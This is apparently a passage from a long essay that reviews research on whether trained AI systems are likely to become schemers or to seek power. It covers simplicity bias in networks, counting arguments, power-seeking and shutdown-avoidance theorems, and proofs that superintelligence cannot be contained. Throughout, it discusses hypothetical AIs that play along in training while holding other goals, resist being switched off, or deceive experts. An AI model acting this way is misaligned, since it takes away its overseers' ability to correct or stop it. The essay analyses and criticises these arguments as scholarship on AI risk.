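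Their main experiment used a tiny network that takes seven bits and returns one. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew as many as 10 billion parameter settings and recorded which function each one gave. The same functions kept turning up, although if all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one twice in 10 billion draws would be about 1.5 × 10^−19. Their frequencies closely followed a curve on which the most common function appears about once in 89 draws, the second most common half as often, the third a third as often, and so on. All the common functions had low complexity.

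The researchers extended this curve to the rarest functions and estimated that the shares range over 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, because nobody can observe a function that turns up once in 10^30 draws. But the observed part of the curve is enough to rule out equal shares.

### Does gradient descent follow the shares?

These shares describe untrained networks. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly takes a few training examples, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the errors on them, and makes those changes. SGD itself might strongly favor some outcomes over others, in which case the shares would be a poor guide to its results.

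In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this by training a network to sort pictures of handwritten digits into even and odd. The network trained on 10,000 pictures until it got all of them right and then labelled 100 new ones. There are 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) ways to label 100 pictures, and all of them are compatible with a perfect score in training. The researchers trained the network a million times from different random starting points and counted how often each labelling came up. They then estimated how often each would come up if they drew parameters at random and kept only the settings that got every training picture right. Actually drawing parameters this way would take far too long, so they used an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

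Gradient descent and random sampling both put 90% of the probability on the same few tens of labellings, out of about 10^30. The two methods usually agreed on how often each labelling came up to within a factor of ten. The trained networks got 1.88% of the new pictures wrong on average, and random sampling got 1.61% wrong. Only about one in 10^25 of all possible labellings makes three or fewer mistakes. Most of the preference for good labellings was therefore there before training began, and gradient descent was not needed to explain why the networks did well.

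The researchers found similar agreement for pictures of clothes, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and for several variants of SGD. They also found smaller differences that depend on the training settings. They could only compare labellings that turn up often enough to be counted. For labellings with many mistakes, they could estimate the shares but had to conjecture that SGD follows them.

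A more direct test is to train networks without gradients, as Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) did with several methods in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. The crudest method, guess-and-check, draws random parameters until some setting fits all the training examples. Chiang and colleagues reported that, with few training examples, these methods did about as well as SGD on new examples. Guess-and-check is practical only for very small training sets. One test, shown in the paper's slides, used 16 pictures from two classes. If every guess had an even chance of getting each picture right, fitting 16 pictures would take about 65,000 guesses and fitting 100 would take about 10^30.

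So nobody can run guess-and-check on a large system, and theorists have had to work out what it would do. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that guess-and-check gets better as the network gets deeper but worse as it gets wider, until it is worse than gradient descent.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for ordinary networks. Their learner picks uniformly among all the parameter settings that fit the data, which they call the "dumbest possible" learning rule. It does well without looking for simplicity, as long as a simple explanation exists. Suppose a small network, of width w and depth d, could explain the data. A large network, of width W and depth D, then has a vast number of settings that do the same job, because the small network can be built into it in so many ways. As a result, the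 chance of a wrong answer on a new input is at most about wdWD ÷ n, where n is the number of training examples, leaving out constants and logarithms. If the large network is 1,000 units wide and 20 layers deep, and the small one is 10 wide and 3 deep, wdWD is 600,000. Classical theory would have required at least as many examples as the large network has parameters, which is around 20 million.

### How strong the preference has to be

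A preference for simple functions can be very strong and still be too weak for a network to do well on inputs it wasn't trained on. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by varying the strength of the preference. (Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit.) They used functions of seven bits, trained a network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested it on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit the training inputs. A learner that picked among those functions with equal probability did no better than chance on the test inputs.

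When the researchers gave the network's random starting parameters a narrow spread, it had a strong bias toward simple functions, and the trained network did well when the function it had to learn was simple. A wide spread weakened the bias, and the network did much worse. The simplest functions still had shares about 10^25 times the average.

It failed because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K, and if each has a share of about 2^(−aK), all of them together have

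2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

If a is 1, the two factors cancel, and complex functions as a group are no likelier than simple ones. If a is 0.5, each function of complexity 60 is about a million times less likely than one of complexity 20, but all the functions of complexity 60 together are about a million times likelier than all those of complexity 20. Estimating how likely training is to produce a given kind of goal likewise requires multiplying the number of such goals by how strongly training favours each one.

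### The shapes of RNA

The same mathematics applies to RNA, a chain molecule that living cells use for many tasks. Each link is one of four chemical letters, so there are 4^100 possible chains of 100 letters, about 1.6 × 10^60. A chain folds back on itself into a shape that affects what it can do. Many different chains fold into the same shape, just as many parameter settings give the same function. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the simplicity bound also predicts this map from chains to shapes very well.

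The physicist Ard Louis, who worked on several of these network papers, and other colleagues later compared the RNA shapes in a database of natural molecules with the shapes that random chains fold into. Natural RNA takes only shapes that random chains produce often, and the vast majority of possible shapes don't appear at all. A shape's frequency among random chains was also a good guide to its frequency in nature. No one could have predicted these results from the number of possible shapes alone.

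Natural selection still matters, since a useless shape won't last. But selection can only work on shapes that mutation has already found, and mutation finds the common ones first. The parallel with AI is partly reassuring but also uncomfortable, because a goal, like a shape, can be easy to find without being good for anyone.

### Counting parameter settings

Belrose and Pope's parody of counting arguments counts functions and wrongly predicts that networks can't learn to add. The AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that such arguments should count parameter settings instead, because training selects among those. A function that carries over to new examples is produced by far more settings than one that merely memorises, so counting settings would have predicted that networks learn to add. The parody therefore discredits only arguments that count functions.

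The experiments support Hubinger on this point. Madhow and Wang's theorem is a counting argument, and it gives the right answer about overfitting without relying on any special property of gradient descent. The overfitting case therefore doesn't show that counting can never tell us anything about trained networks.

But his reply also weakens the argument it was meant to defend. Carlsmith's claim that there are "more" schemers than other models with high scores depends on the wide range of goals a schemer could have. Counting each of those goals once repeats the mistake of counting each function once. To repair the argument, one would have to take the parameter settings that do well in training and compare the share that give schemers with the share that give honest models. Nobody has measured either share for a system capable of scheming.

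A goal's length is the number of bits it takes to build the goal into a network, and a small change in length can reverse which outcome is more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a goal's share is 2 to the power of minus its length, and that the intended goal takes 30 bits, so its share is 2^−30. Suppose also that there are 2^20 schemer-like goals, about a million, and that each takes 45 bits, including whatever the network needs in order to decide to play along. Together they have a share of 2^20 × 2^−45 = 2^−25, so a schemer is 32 times as likely as an honest model. If playing along takes ten more bits, the schemers' total share falls to 2^−35, and the honest model is 32 times as likely as a schemer. The schemer-like goals outnumber the intended one by about a million to one in both cases, so the ten bits alone reverse the result, and nobody knows how to measure the lengths that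 accurately.

People have tried to settle the matter by arguing about which kind of model is simpler. Carlsmith discusses the idea that schemers might be, because a schemer can have any goal, including a very simple one. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means "has a short description in a language that gives likely things short descriptions", then calling schemers simple is the same as calling them likely, so their simplicity can't be used to infer that they are likely. This is a good objection to anyone who judges simplicity by how short a goal sounds in English. "Maximise paperclips" is two words, but what matters is how much of a network it takes to make that goal guide everything the system does.

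Belrose and Pope also give two reasons to think that networks' actual biases make scheming less likely. They offer these in answer to Carlsmith's challenge to name something that training favours and schemers lack. The first is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it is no longer in a test. The second is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve.

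Both reasons seem weaker for current systems than for small networks. Adding the word "not" to a request can reverse what a language model does, so a preference for gradual changes evidently doesn't stop training from producing abrupt ones when they are useful. Language models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they don't have to fit all their reasoning into one pass through the network. The preferences may still make scheming less likely, but they hardly support a probability as low as the 0.1% Belrose and Pope suggest.

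### The intended goal or a crude substitute

Simplicity could also favour something that is neither the intended goal nor scheming. In the earlier example of ten features that depend on one thing the AI learns, the AI might learn what its developers meant or a cruder rule that usually agrees with it. The cruder rule is a concern because, when Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained the network with the strong preference for simplicity on small functions, the function it learned most often was typically simpler than the correct one.

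For pictures and text, people call such cruder rules shortcuts. A network that has to recognise cows might learn to look for grass. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on some superficial feature of the training examples, because evolution took millions of years to solve the problems that machine learning works on, and engineers have puzzled over them for decades. Such a solution may do well on examples that the developers held back, because these usually contain the same feature, and fail only once people use the system somewhere else. One remedy the article proposes is to train a deliberately weak network on the same data. If the weak network does well on an example, that example probably contains a shortcut.

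These results on networks don't by themselves support a conclusion about goals, because they cover only new inputs that resemble the training data. In the digit experiment, the new pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures. Madhow and Wang's theorem also concerns new inputs from the same source as the old ones. An AI that shares its developers' goal, an AI that pursues a crude substitute and a schemer might all behave identically on such inputs, and all three would then count as successes by the standards of these experiments. Their behavior would differ only in situations that training didn't cover.

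Suppose a company trains an assistant on ratings from users. The intended goal is to give true and useful answers, and the crude substitute is to give answers that users like. If users always preferred the true answer, both goals would fit the ratings perfectly, and the network's inductive biases would determine which one it learned. But users sometimes prefer a flattering falsehood, so the substitute fits the ratings better, and a learner that tries to fit every rating won't learn the intended goal, however simple it is. Madhow and Wang proved a version of their theorem for data in which somebody has corrupted some of the answers, and the learner can still come close to the truth if few enough are corrupted. This helps with scattered mistakes, but it doesn't obviously help when the mistakes follow a pattern that a small network could learn, because then the pattern is a simple explanation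 too.

Researchers have trained agents that learned the wrong goal from a cue like this. Results about functions of seven bits can't show how often this happens in large systems.

### Garfinkel's house-cleaning robot

One reason for optimism is that a crude substitute often makes a system bad at its job. Garfinkel made this argument in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020). He first extended his point about cars without steering wheels to the goals that evolution gave us. The contents of a room can lie in pieces in far more ways than they can be intact, so most possible preferences about the room would involve tearing everything in it apart, but people rarely want to do that. According to Garfinkel, one has to ask whether the process that produces a thing tends to produce benign versions of it.

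Garfinkel thinks machine learning might make it hard to build a capable system with the wrong goals, because a system gets its goals and its abilities from the same training. His example is a house-cleaning robot whose developers reward it only for reducing the amount of dust. It might throw out the carpets and the cat, since both produce dust. Its wrong goal would make it a bad cleaner, and the developers would have to keep working until it took account of what people want from a clean house. By the time it was good enough to sell, it would have learned a good deal about human preferences. The classic arguments tend to imagine that developers first create a powerful intelligence and then work out what to make it want. If Garfinkel is right, developers who fail to give a system the right goals will usually also fail to make it capable.

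It also helps that machines can learn things people can't define exactly, as with Grace's generated faces. The interviewers' summary adds the example of systems that fly helicopters.

The standard reply replaces the robot with an AI that plans cities. Anyone can see within minutes that a robot has thrown out the cat, but the faults of a city plan may take 30 years to appear, and even then people will disagree about whether the plan caused them. Developers can't wait 30 years for each round of feedback, so they would have to reward plans that look good to experts now. An AI trained this way could become extremely good at producing plans that experts admire, and the developers might mistake this for skill at planning cities.

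Such an AI isn't really a good city planner, so a defender of Garfinkel could answer that its goals and abilities are still tied together. That is true of its ability to plan cities, but the AI could still do harm if it is excellent at persuading experts and has learned to plan ahead from other tasks with quick feedback. The link between goals and abilities protects people only where a bad goal leads to failures that they can see and are willing to fix before releasing the system.

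Garfinkel also expects progress to be fairly gradual, which would give developers more chances to notice flaws. If a basic flaw makes AI systems deceive their designers, weaker systems should show it first and do less damage. This seems right for flaws like the robot's, but it is less reassuring about the city planner, because a weak version of that system would also look fine for years.

### Why trained systems aren't built from separate parts

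Beren Millidge makes a related argument in *Orthogonality is expensive*, but only about orthogonality at runtime, the idea that a single AI could switch to any goal while it is running. He distinguishes this from orthogonality in design, the idea that one could build an AI for any goal, which is close to Bostrom's thesis.

An AI with full orthogonality at runtime would have three separate parts. One would predict the results of each possible action, another would score those results, and a planner would pick the action with the best score. Changing the goal would only require replacing the part that gives the scores. But planning from scratch at each step takes an enormous amount of computation. Many systems trained by reinforcement learning avoid this by learning directly which action to take in which situation. Like a commuter who knows the way to work by heart, they can act quickly and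 with little computation, but what they have learned is of little use if the goal changes.

An AI that learns only from reward can be even less flexible. It may never store facts that don't affect that reward, so it couldn't use them for another goal. Because flexibility takes so many resources, Millidge expects real systems to fall somewhere between complete flexibility and complete specialisation, depending on what resources their developers have and what they need.

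As a commenter pointed out, this doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only what is possible. In the same discussion, Millidge said he needed a better name than "orthogonality" for what he meant. The argument matters more when the thesis is read as a claim about probability. If a trained system has no separate place for its goal, one can't estimate what it will want by imagining a goal picked at random to fill it. The goal depends on which habits and knowledge the training rewarded.

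Whether this is good news depends on the task. Another commenter on Millidge's essay suggested that a system trained to chat will be easy to align with friendly conversation and hard to turn towards seeking power, while the reverse will be true of a system trained to win long strategic games. If so, alignment could get harder as developers move from chatbots to agents that carry out long-term plans, because the training tasks would change even though the set of possible goals would not.

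Millidge's argument applies less well to language models than to game-playing systems. A third commenter observed that models trained on large amounts of text can pursue any goal that is plausible given that text, which covers more or less any goal a human might have. The same model can argue for a policy in one conversation and against it in another. Such a system is quite flexible at runtime, but the range of goals it can pursue depends on its training text, so the content of that text matters a great deal.

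### What the model has read

The experiments on random parameters describe an untrained network. Developers of language models first train them to predict large amounts of text, which is called pretraining, and then train them to be helpful and follow instructions. The second stage starts from parameters that already encode much of what people have written about honesty, ambition and machines that turn on their makers. Some goals that would take many bits to build into an untrained network may take few to build into a pretrained one, because it already has the concepts. This could be as true of "behave like the treacherous computer in a film" as of "do what the user means".

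*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes early experiments with language models trained on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving badly or well. Models trained on more text about misbehaving AI misbehaved more in tests, and those trained on more text about well-behaved AI misbehaved less. Later training to make the models helpful reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

These experiments bear more directly on the question about goals than the results on seven-bit functions do, because they vary one part of the development process and measure how often a model acts badly as a result. Adding some documents to the training text should make no noticeable difference if goals are drawn at random from everything possible, or if good behaviour comes automatically with ability, so the results fit neither view. The tests can't distinguish a model with better goals from one that has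 learned how a good AI is supposed to answer, and the models were much smaller than the ones that companies sell. In either case, the set of possible agents was the same for every model in the experiment, and the developers' choice of text shifted the odds.

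## Theorems about most reward functions

Agents with very different final goals might behave alike in some ways. Agents whose goals are to make paperclips, calculate more digits of pi or cure cancer would all achieve more if nobody switched them off and if they had more money and computing power. Instrumental convergence is the idea that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed it in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. Bostrom inferred that because such goals are so widely useful, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

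If nearly every possible goal gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown, one can predict that a real project's AI will resist it, even without knowing which goal the AI will have. Several researchers have tried to support this reasoning with theorems.

### An agent that can shut down

Most of the theorems are about Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds for an agent to act in. Each has a list of states, such as the squares a robot can stand on, and a list of actions. For each state and action, a rule gives the probability of each possible next state, regardless of how the agent reached the current one. A reward function assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent collects each time it is in that state. A policy determines what the agent does in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy would get the agent more reward overall. Later rewards may count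 for less, depending on the discount rate γ (gamma). With γ = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay.

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose between two other final states. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so the three states are equally likely to have the highest reward. If the agent wants the final state with the highest reward, shutting down is optimal with probability 1/3 and staying on is optimal with probability 2/3. If staying on leads to a choice of n final states, it is optimal with probability n/(n + 1), which is about 91% for ten states and 99% for 99.

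These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If A and B always have the same reward, perhaps because they differ only in something the agent doesn't care about, the probability falls to 1/2, and adding more states with that same reward doesn't raise it. If the developers always give shutting down the highest reward, the probability falls to zero.

### What "most" means

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved general results of this kind without settling on one distribution. They start from any reward function and consider its permutations, which are all the ways of dealing out the same numbers among the states. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a small example from the video game Pac-Man, in which going left means death by a ghost and going right leads to a cherry or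 an apple. With shutdown in place of the ghost and rewards of 10, 5 and 0, there are six permutations:

| Reward for shutdown | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | stay on |

Staying on is optimal in four of the six permutations. When shutdown has the top reward, swapping that reward with either A's or B's makes staying on optimal. Each permutation that favours shutdown therefore corresponds to two that favour staying on.

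Turner and colleagues say an action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the action as favour the alternative. "Most" can therefore mean barely half. They also count every permutation equally, although they acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely in practice.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it like this:

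POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects when it starts in state s, and the average is over some distribution of reward functions R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, which is the average reward of a single state. A very patient agent has a power of 2/3 if it can settle in the better of two states, and 3/4 if it can settle in the best of three.

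Suppose the states can be relabeled so that everything an agent could do in a small room matches something it could do in a large room. Turner and colleagues proved that the agent then has at least as much power in the large room as in the small one under most distributions over reward functions. If the agent can enter each room only by choosing it at the start, choosing the large room is also optimal for most reward functions.

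Exact counterparts like this are rare, but another of their results is easier to apply. It covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. These agents tend to go where there are more states they could stay in forever. A shutdown state is only one such state and leads to no others, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions as long as the agent could stay in at least two other states. In Pac-Man, dodging the ghost is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

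The definition of power doesn't guarantee that seeking it is optimal, as a counterexample in the same paper shows. One road leads to a crossroads from which the agent can reach three final states, and another leads to a crossroads from which it can reach only two of those three. With independent uniform rewards, the first road gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal only a third of the time. The rest of the time, both roads lead to the best final state, and the first road is a detour. Keeping options open can also be harmless. For example, it gives a robot a reason not to break a vase, because the damage can't be undone.

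Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems assume a finite world, an agent that sees everything in it, and an optimal policy, whereas agents on real tasks usually see only part of their surroundings and rarely learn optimal policies. Developers also try to choose a good reward function, so they don't end up with an arbitrary permutation. Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function without bad incentives. That may be true, but it depends on how well developers choose, which the theorems don't cover.

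### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people tend to run together when they say that AIs will seek power:

- *Usefulness*: power would help agents to achieve their goals, for a wide range of goals.
- *Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- *Catastrophic pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and disastrously lose control.

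Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Carlsmith's multi-premise argument, which Thorstad is criticising, requires AIs to pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

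The bank example doesn't quite carry over to the theorems. A reward function covers everything an agent cares about, so an agent with scruples about robbery would have a reward function that makes robbery very bad, and its optimal policy would not rob the bank. If staying on is optimal for some reward function, an agent that acts optimally on it does stay on. So within the model, there is no gap between what is useful overall and what the agent pursues. The gap reappears when one asks how many real agents have each kind of reward function, because a permutation can turn a scrupulous agent's reward function into one that rewards robbery highly.

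Thorstad also accuses Turner and colleagues of shifting to a different premise. Their results are about avoiding shutdown, which he thinks matters only later in the argument, when someone objects that people could switch off an AI that was trying to disempower them. The results don't show that an AI would try to disempower people. This criticism slightly understates the importance of the theorems, since they cover agents with any goal. A robot that only wants to fetch coffee is a problem if it stops people from switching it off, even if it isn't trying to disempower them.

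He is right about catastrophic pursuit, though. These decision processes include no people for the agent to disempower. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet formally understand whether power-seeking tends to disempower anyone. They define power as the ability to reach one's goals, so an agent could seek it for a benign goal such as saving whales.

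### Counting sheep in Dreamland

Thorstad's Dreamland example replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave, and it can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, Dreamland offers more options than staying out, and the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. If rewards are drawn independently, staying out leads to two final states, and Dreamland contains 98, then entering Dreamland is optimal for a patient agent in 98% of draws.

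If defenders of the theorems accept this result, they must also accept that developers can easily make AIs safe by teaching them about Dreamland. If they reply that a clever agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, they are relying on what the agent cares about instead of counting states.

Someone could accept the result but deny that the remedy is easy. An agent outside Dreamland could presumably also build a machine and count sheep on it, so the outside world contains a copy of Dreamland along with everything else. The theorem would then imply, as before, that staying out is better under most reward functions.

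The other reply is harder to defend. A counter with 20 binary digits has about a million states, so we can make either side of the choice as large as we like by describing it in more detail. Most real goals would treat those million states alike. We have to know something about an agent's goals to say how many states of the outside world make a difference to it, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

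### Permuting an agent's values

Permuting an agent's values also shows little about what that agent will do. Thorstad imagines a world with eight states and an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it shuts down. Only one in eight permutations of these values assigns the 3 to shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The other permutations matter only if the agent could easily have had those values instead.

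He doubts that this is generally true. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he finds it implausible that different parents or a different upbringing could easily have swapped the two numbers. Adding blackmailing and murdering her to the options means that three quarters of the permutations favour some crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

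This argument works against anyone who treats the share of permutations as a probability, but it isn't yet a reason to feel safe. Thorstad offers one by supposing that a superintelligence would be good enough at learning about morality to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But a superintelligence could reach that conclusion without acting on it. Häggström's machine, whose only goal is to win at Go, could accept the conclusion and still pursue that goal.

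His evidence from language models has a similar weakness. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it said no, on sensible moral grounds. This counts against the old worry that machines would follow instructions absurdly literally, but it is much weaker evidence of how a system would behave if it were running the research.

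### Systems that developers can redirect

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They considered any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. A procedure is retargetable if changing the setting redirects it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose each setting that leads to shutdown has n permutations that lead to staying on, and no two shutdown settings share any of these. Then the settings that lead to staying on outnumber those that lead to shutdown by at least n to one. This result covers procedures that are far from optimal, including some that learn by trial and error, but not one that does the same thing whatever its setting.

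The theorem counts permutations, as before, without assuming a probability distribution over settings, and the majority can be very large. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple. Suppose a reward function assigns a number to every picture that could be on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more pictures are possible outside the first room than inside it, so leaving the room is optimal for the great majority of permutations. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never found its way out of the room, so no choice of reward could make it leave. Better algorithms explore further, and Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, which would strengthen the tendency to seek power.

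In the same game, the result depends on what one counts. The player has five possible first moves, so settings that favour another move outnumber those that favour climbing down the ladder by four to one. If climbing down is the only way to survive, most settings lead to death when one counts first moves, but most lead to survival when one counts what could be on the screen later. Counting later outcomes is probably more relevant, since people want AI systems that achieve results.

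But if developers can redirect a system to many outcomes, they can also direct it to the ones they want. Nearly all the addresses a passenger could give a taxi driver are wrong, but most passengers still get home because they know the right one. The ratio of bad settings to good ones is worrying only if developers can't tell which goal their setting will produce.

### Goals that fit the training

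Developers might choose a reward function well and still get an agent with a different goal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) studied this case at DeepMind in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so getting the coin and reaching the end are both training-compatible goals.

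They assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal in this set. The agent then enters a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Its training didn't depend on the rewards of the states it can now reach, so rearranging those rewards among the states always gives another goal in the set. If there are n states that the agent could keep returning to, and it is patient enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set make it avoid shutdown. With 1,000 such states, that is at least 99.9%.

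Of these theorems, this one comes closest to the probability reading, because it takes training into account. But its result depends almost entirely on the assumption of equal chances. The theorem requires that no state from training is reachable from the new situation, and that the agent never visited the shutdown state in training. It therefore doesn't apply if a developer regularly shuts an agent down in training and rewards it for going along with this.

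Giving every goal an equal chance also means assuming that training has no influence on what the agent wants in unfamiliar states. The same assumption wrongly implied that networks can't learn to add. Goals can carry over from training in the wrong way. When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. But its goal was still closely connected with its training, whereas random rewards over the new states would have sent it almost anywhere. Krakovna and Kramar themselves list the random choice of goal among the simplifying assumptions they want others to relax or test.

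### Agents with random desires

In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what agents would choose if their intrinsic desires were selected at random. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, he found that such agents would be biased towards certain choices, including preserving their current desires and leaving more choices open later, but not guaranteed to make them. He questions how strong these biases are, and their strength depends on how one specifies the distribution of desires. *The Veto Variable* uses instrumental convergence as supporting evidence but concedes that the size of the effect is an open question.

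A bias that raised the chance of an agent choosing the more open-ended of two options from 50% to 52% would be real but too small to predict much from. Thorstad reports that Gallow also doubts that disempowering people would keep an AI's options open, because it might leave the AI fewer agents to interact with.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. His agents maximise expected utility, and he assumes as little as possible about the probability distribution from which their utility functions are drawn. Swapping the utilities of different outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged, every region of possible utilities must have a nonzero probability, and the agent must prefer some outcomes to others. The utilities of different outcomes needn't be independent.

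An agent has more power, on his account, if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He makes "wider" precise in three ways, and the strength of the effect depends on which one uses:

- *Inclusion*: one option lets the agent do everything that the other does, and something more. A random agent is then more likely than not to choose it, but the theorem gives no figure above 50%.
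- *Interiority*: one option extends the other in every direction, as extra money might if it helped with any goal at all. A random agent then chooses it with probability 1.
- *Permuted inclusion*: one option includes the other only after one relabels the outcomes. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose it, but the chance can be exactly 50%.

Tarsney illustrates permuted inclusion with three outcomes. Going up gives them probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which swaps the first two probabilities, and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The third outcome always has the same probability, so the agent's choice depends only on which of the other two outcomes it prefers. A random agent is equally likely to prefer either, so it is equally likely to go up or down, even though going down offers an extra option.

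An agent that stays on can usually still do nothing, which is all it can do once it is switched off, so the options it keeps by surviving include the one that shutdown leaves it, and normally others. Free information is similar, since an agent can always ignore it.

Tarsney admits that most real choices aren't like this, because each option closes off something that another leaves open. An AI that seizes a data centre gains computing power but loses its owners' cooperation, so neither situation includes all the options of the other. He proves that no convergent instrumental goal, power included, can rank every pair of options an agent might face. Where options are unranked, instrumental convergence doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

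Tarsney thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense, because an agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would seem to give up nothing by taking that power, unless it cared how the outcome came about. For example, an agent that wants people to stay in charge can't get what it wants by taking charge. A random agent probably doesn't want that, but developers would try hard to build one that does. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves, since it isn't clear how hard it will be to train power-seeking tendencies out of an AI.

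### Turner's change of mind

Alexander Turner, who led the work on the original theorems, now considers them largely irrelevant, along with other counting arguments. He says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems because he had accepted that reinforcement learning creates agents that seek reward. In the methods now in use, he argues, reward mainly controls how strongly each piece of behaviour changes the network's parameters. A network can learn to do what earned reward without having reward as its goal. If so, the optimal policy for a reward function is a poor guide to what training on that function will produce. Turner and Tadepalli had already warned in a footnote that trained networks need not optimise their reward.

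The theorems are still true of optimal policies, despite an author's loss of faith in them. Turner's argument undermines the step from optimal policies to trained systems, even for someone who has an answer to Dreamland.

His reassessment is also limited to disputing the claim that models trained on text, and then lightly on human feedback, will become schemers by themselves. He explicitly excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents, and he still worries about people giving large projects to agents built from language models. Tarsney expects developers to build increasingly agentic systems because these could do a great deal of valuable work. If an agent does a task better by staying on and gathering resources, training on that task will reward it for doing so. We can see this from the task without counting permutations.

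## Theorems about all programs and all problems

Some older theorems of computer science cover every possible program or every possible learning problem. People have used them to argue that nobody could ever make sure a powerful AI is safe. The theorems are correct, but drawing a conclusion about a real project from them requires further assumptions.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no checker can correctly predict, for every program and every input, which will happen. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) compare the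 checker to a library catalogue that records whether each book will ever have a sequel. The catalogue fails when an author looks up their own book and does the opposite of what is recorded there.

Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to nearly every question about what programs do. A property of a program's behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial property, no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether the program has it. The theorem applies to both "never harms anyone" and "adds two numbers correctly".

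### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to AI. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a way to recognise harmful programs. Their proof that no method can recognise all of them has four steps:

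1. Take any program T and any input, and suppose we want to know whether T halts.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on that input, cut off from the outside world, and then does something that harms people.
3. The new program harms people if T halts. If T runs for ever, the new program never reaches the harmful part.
4. A checker that recognised every harmful program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

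If the harmful action is replaced with printing the letter X, the same steps show that no checker can recognise every program that prints an X.

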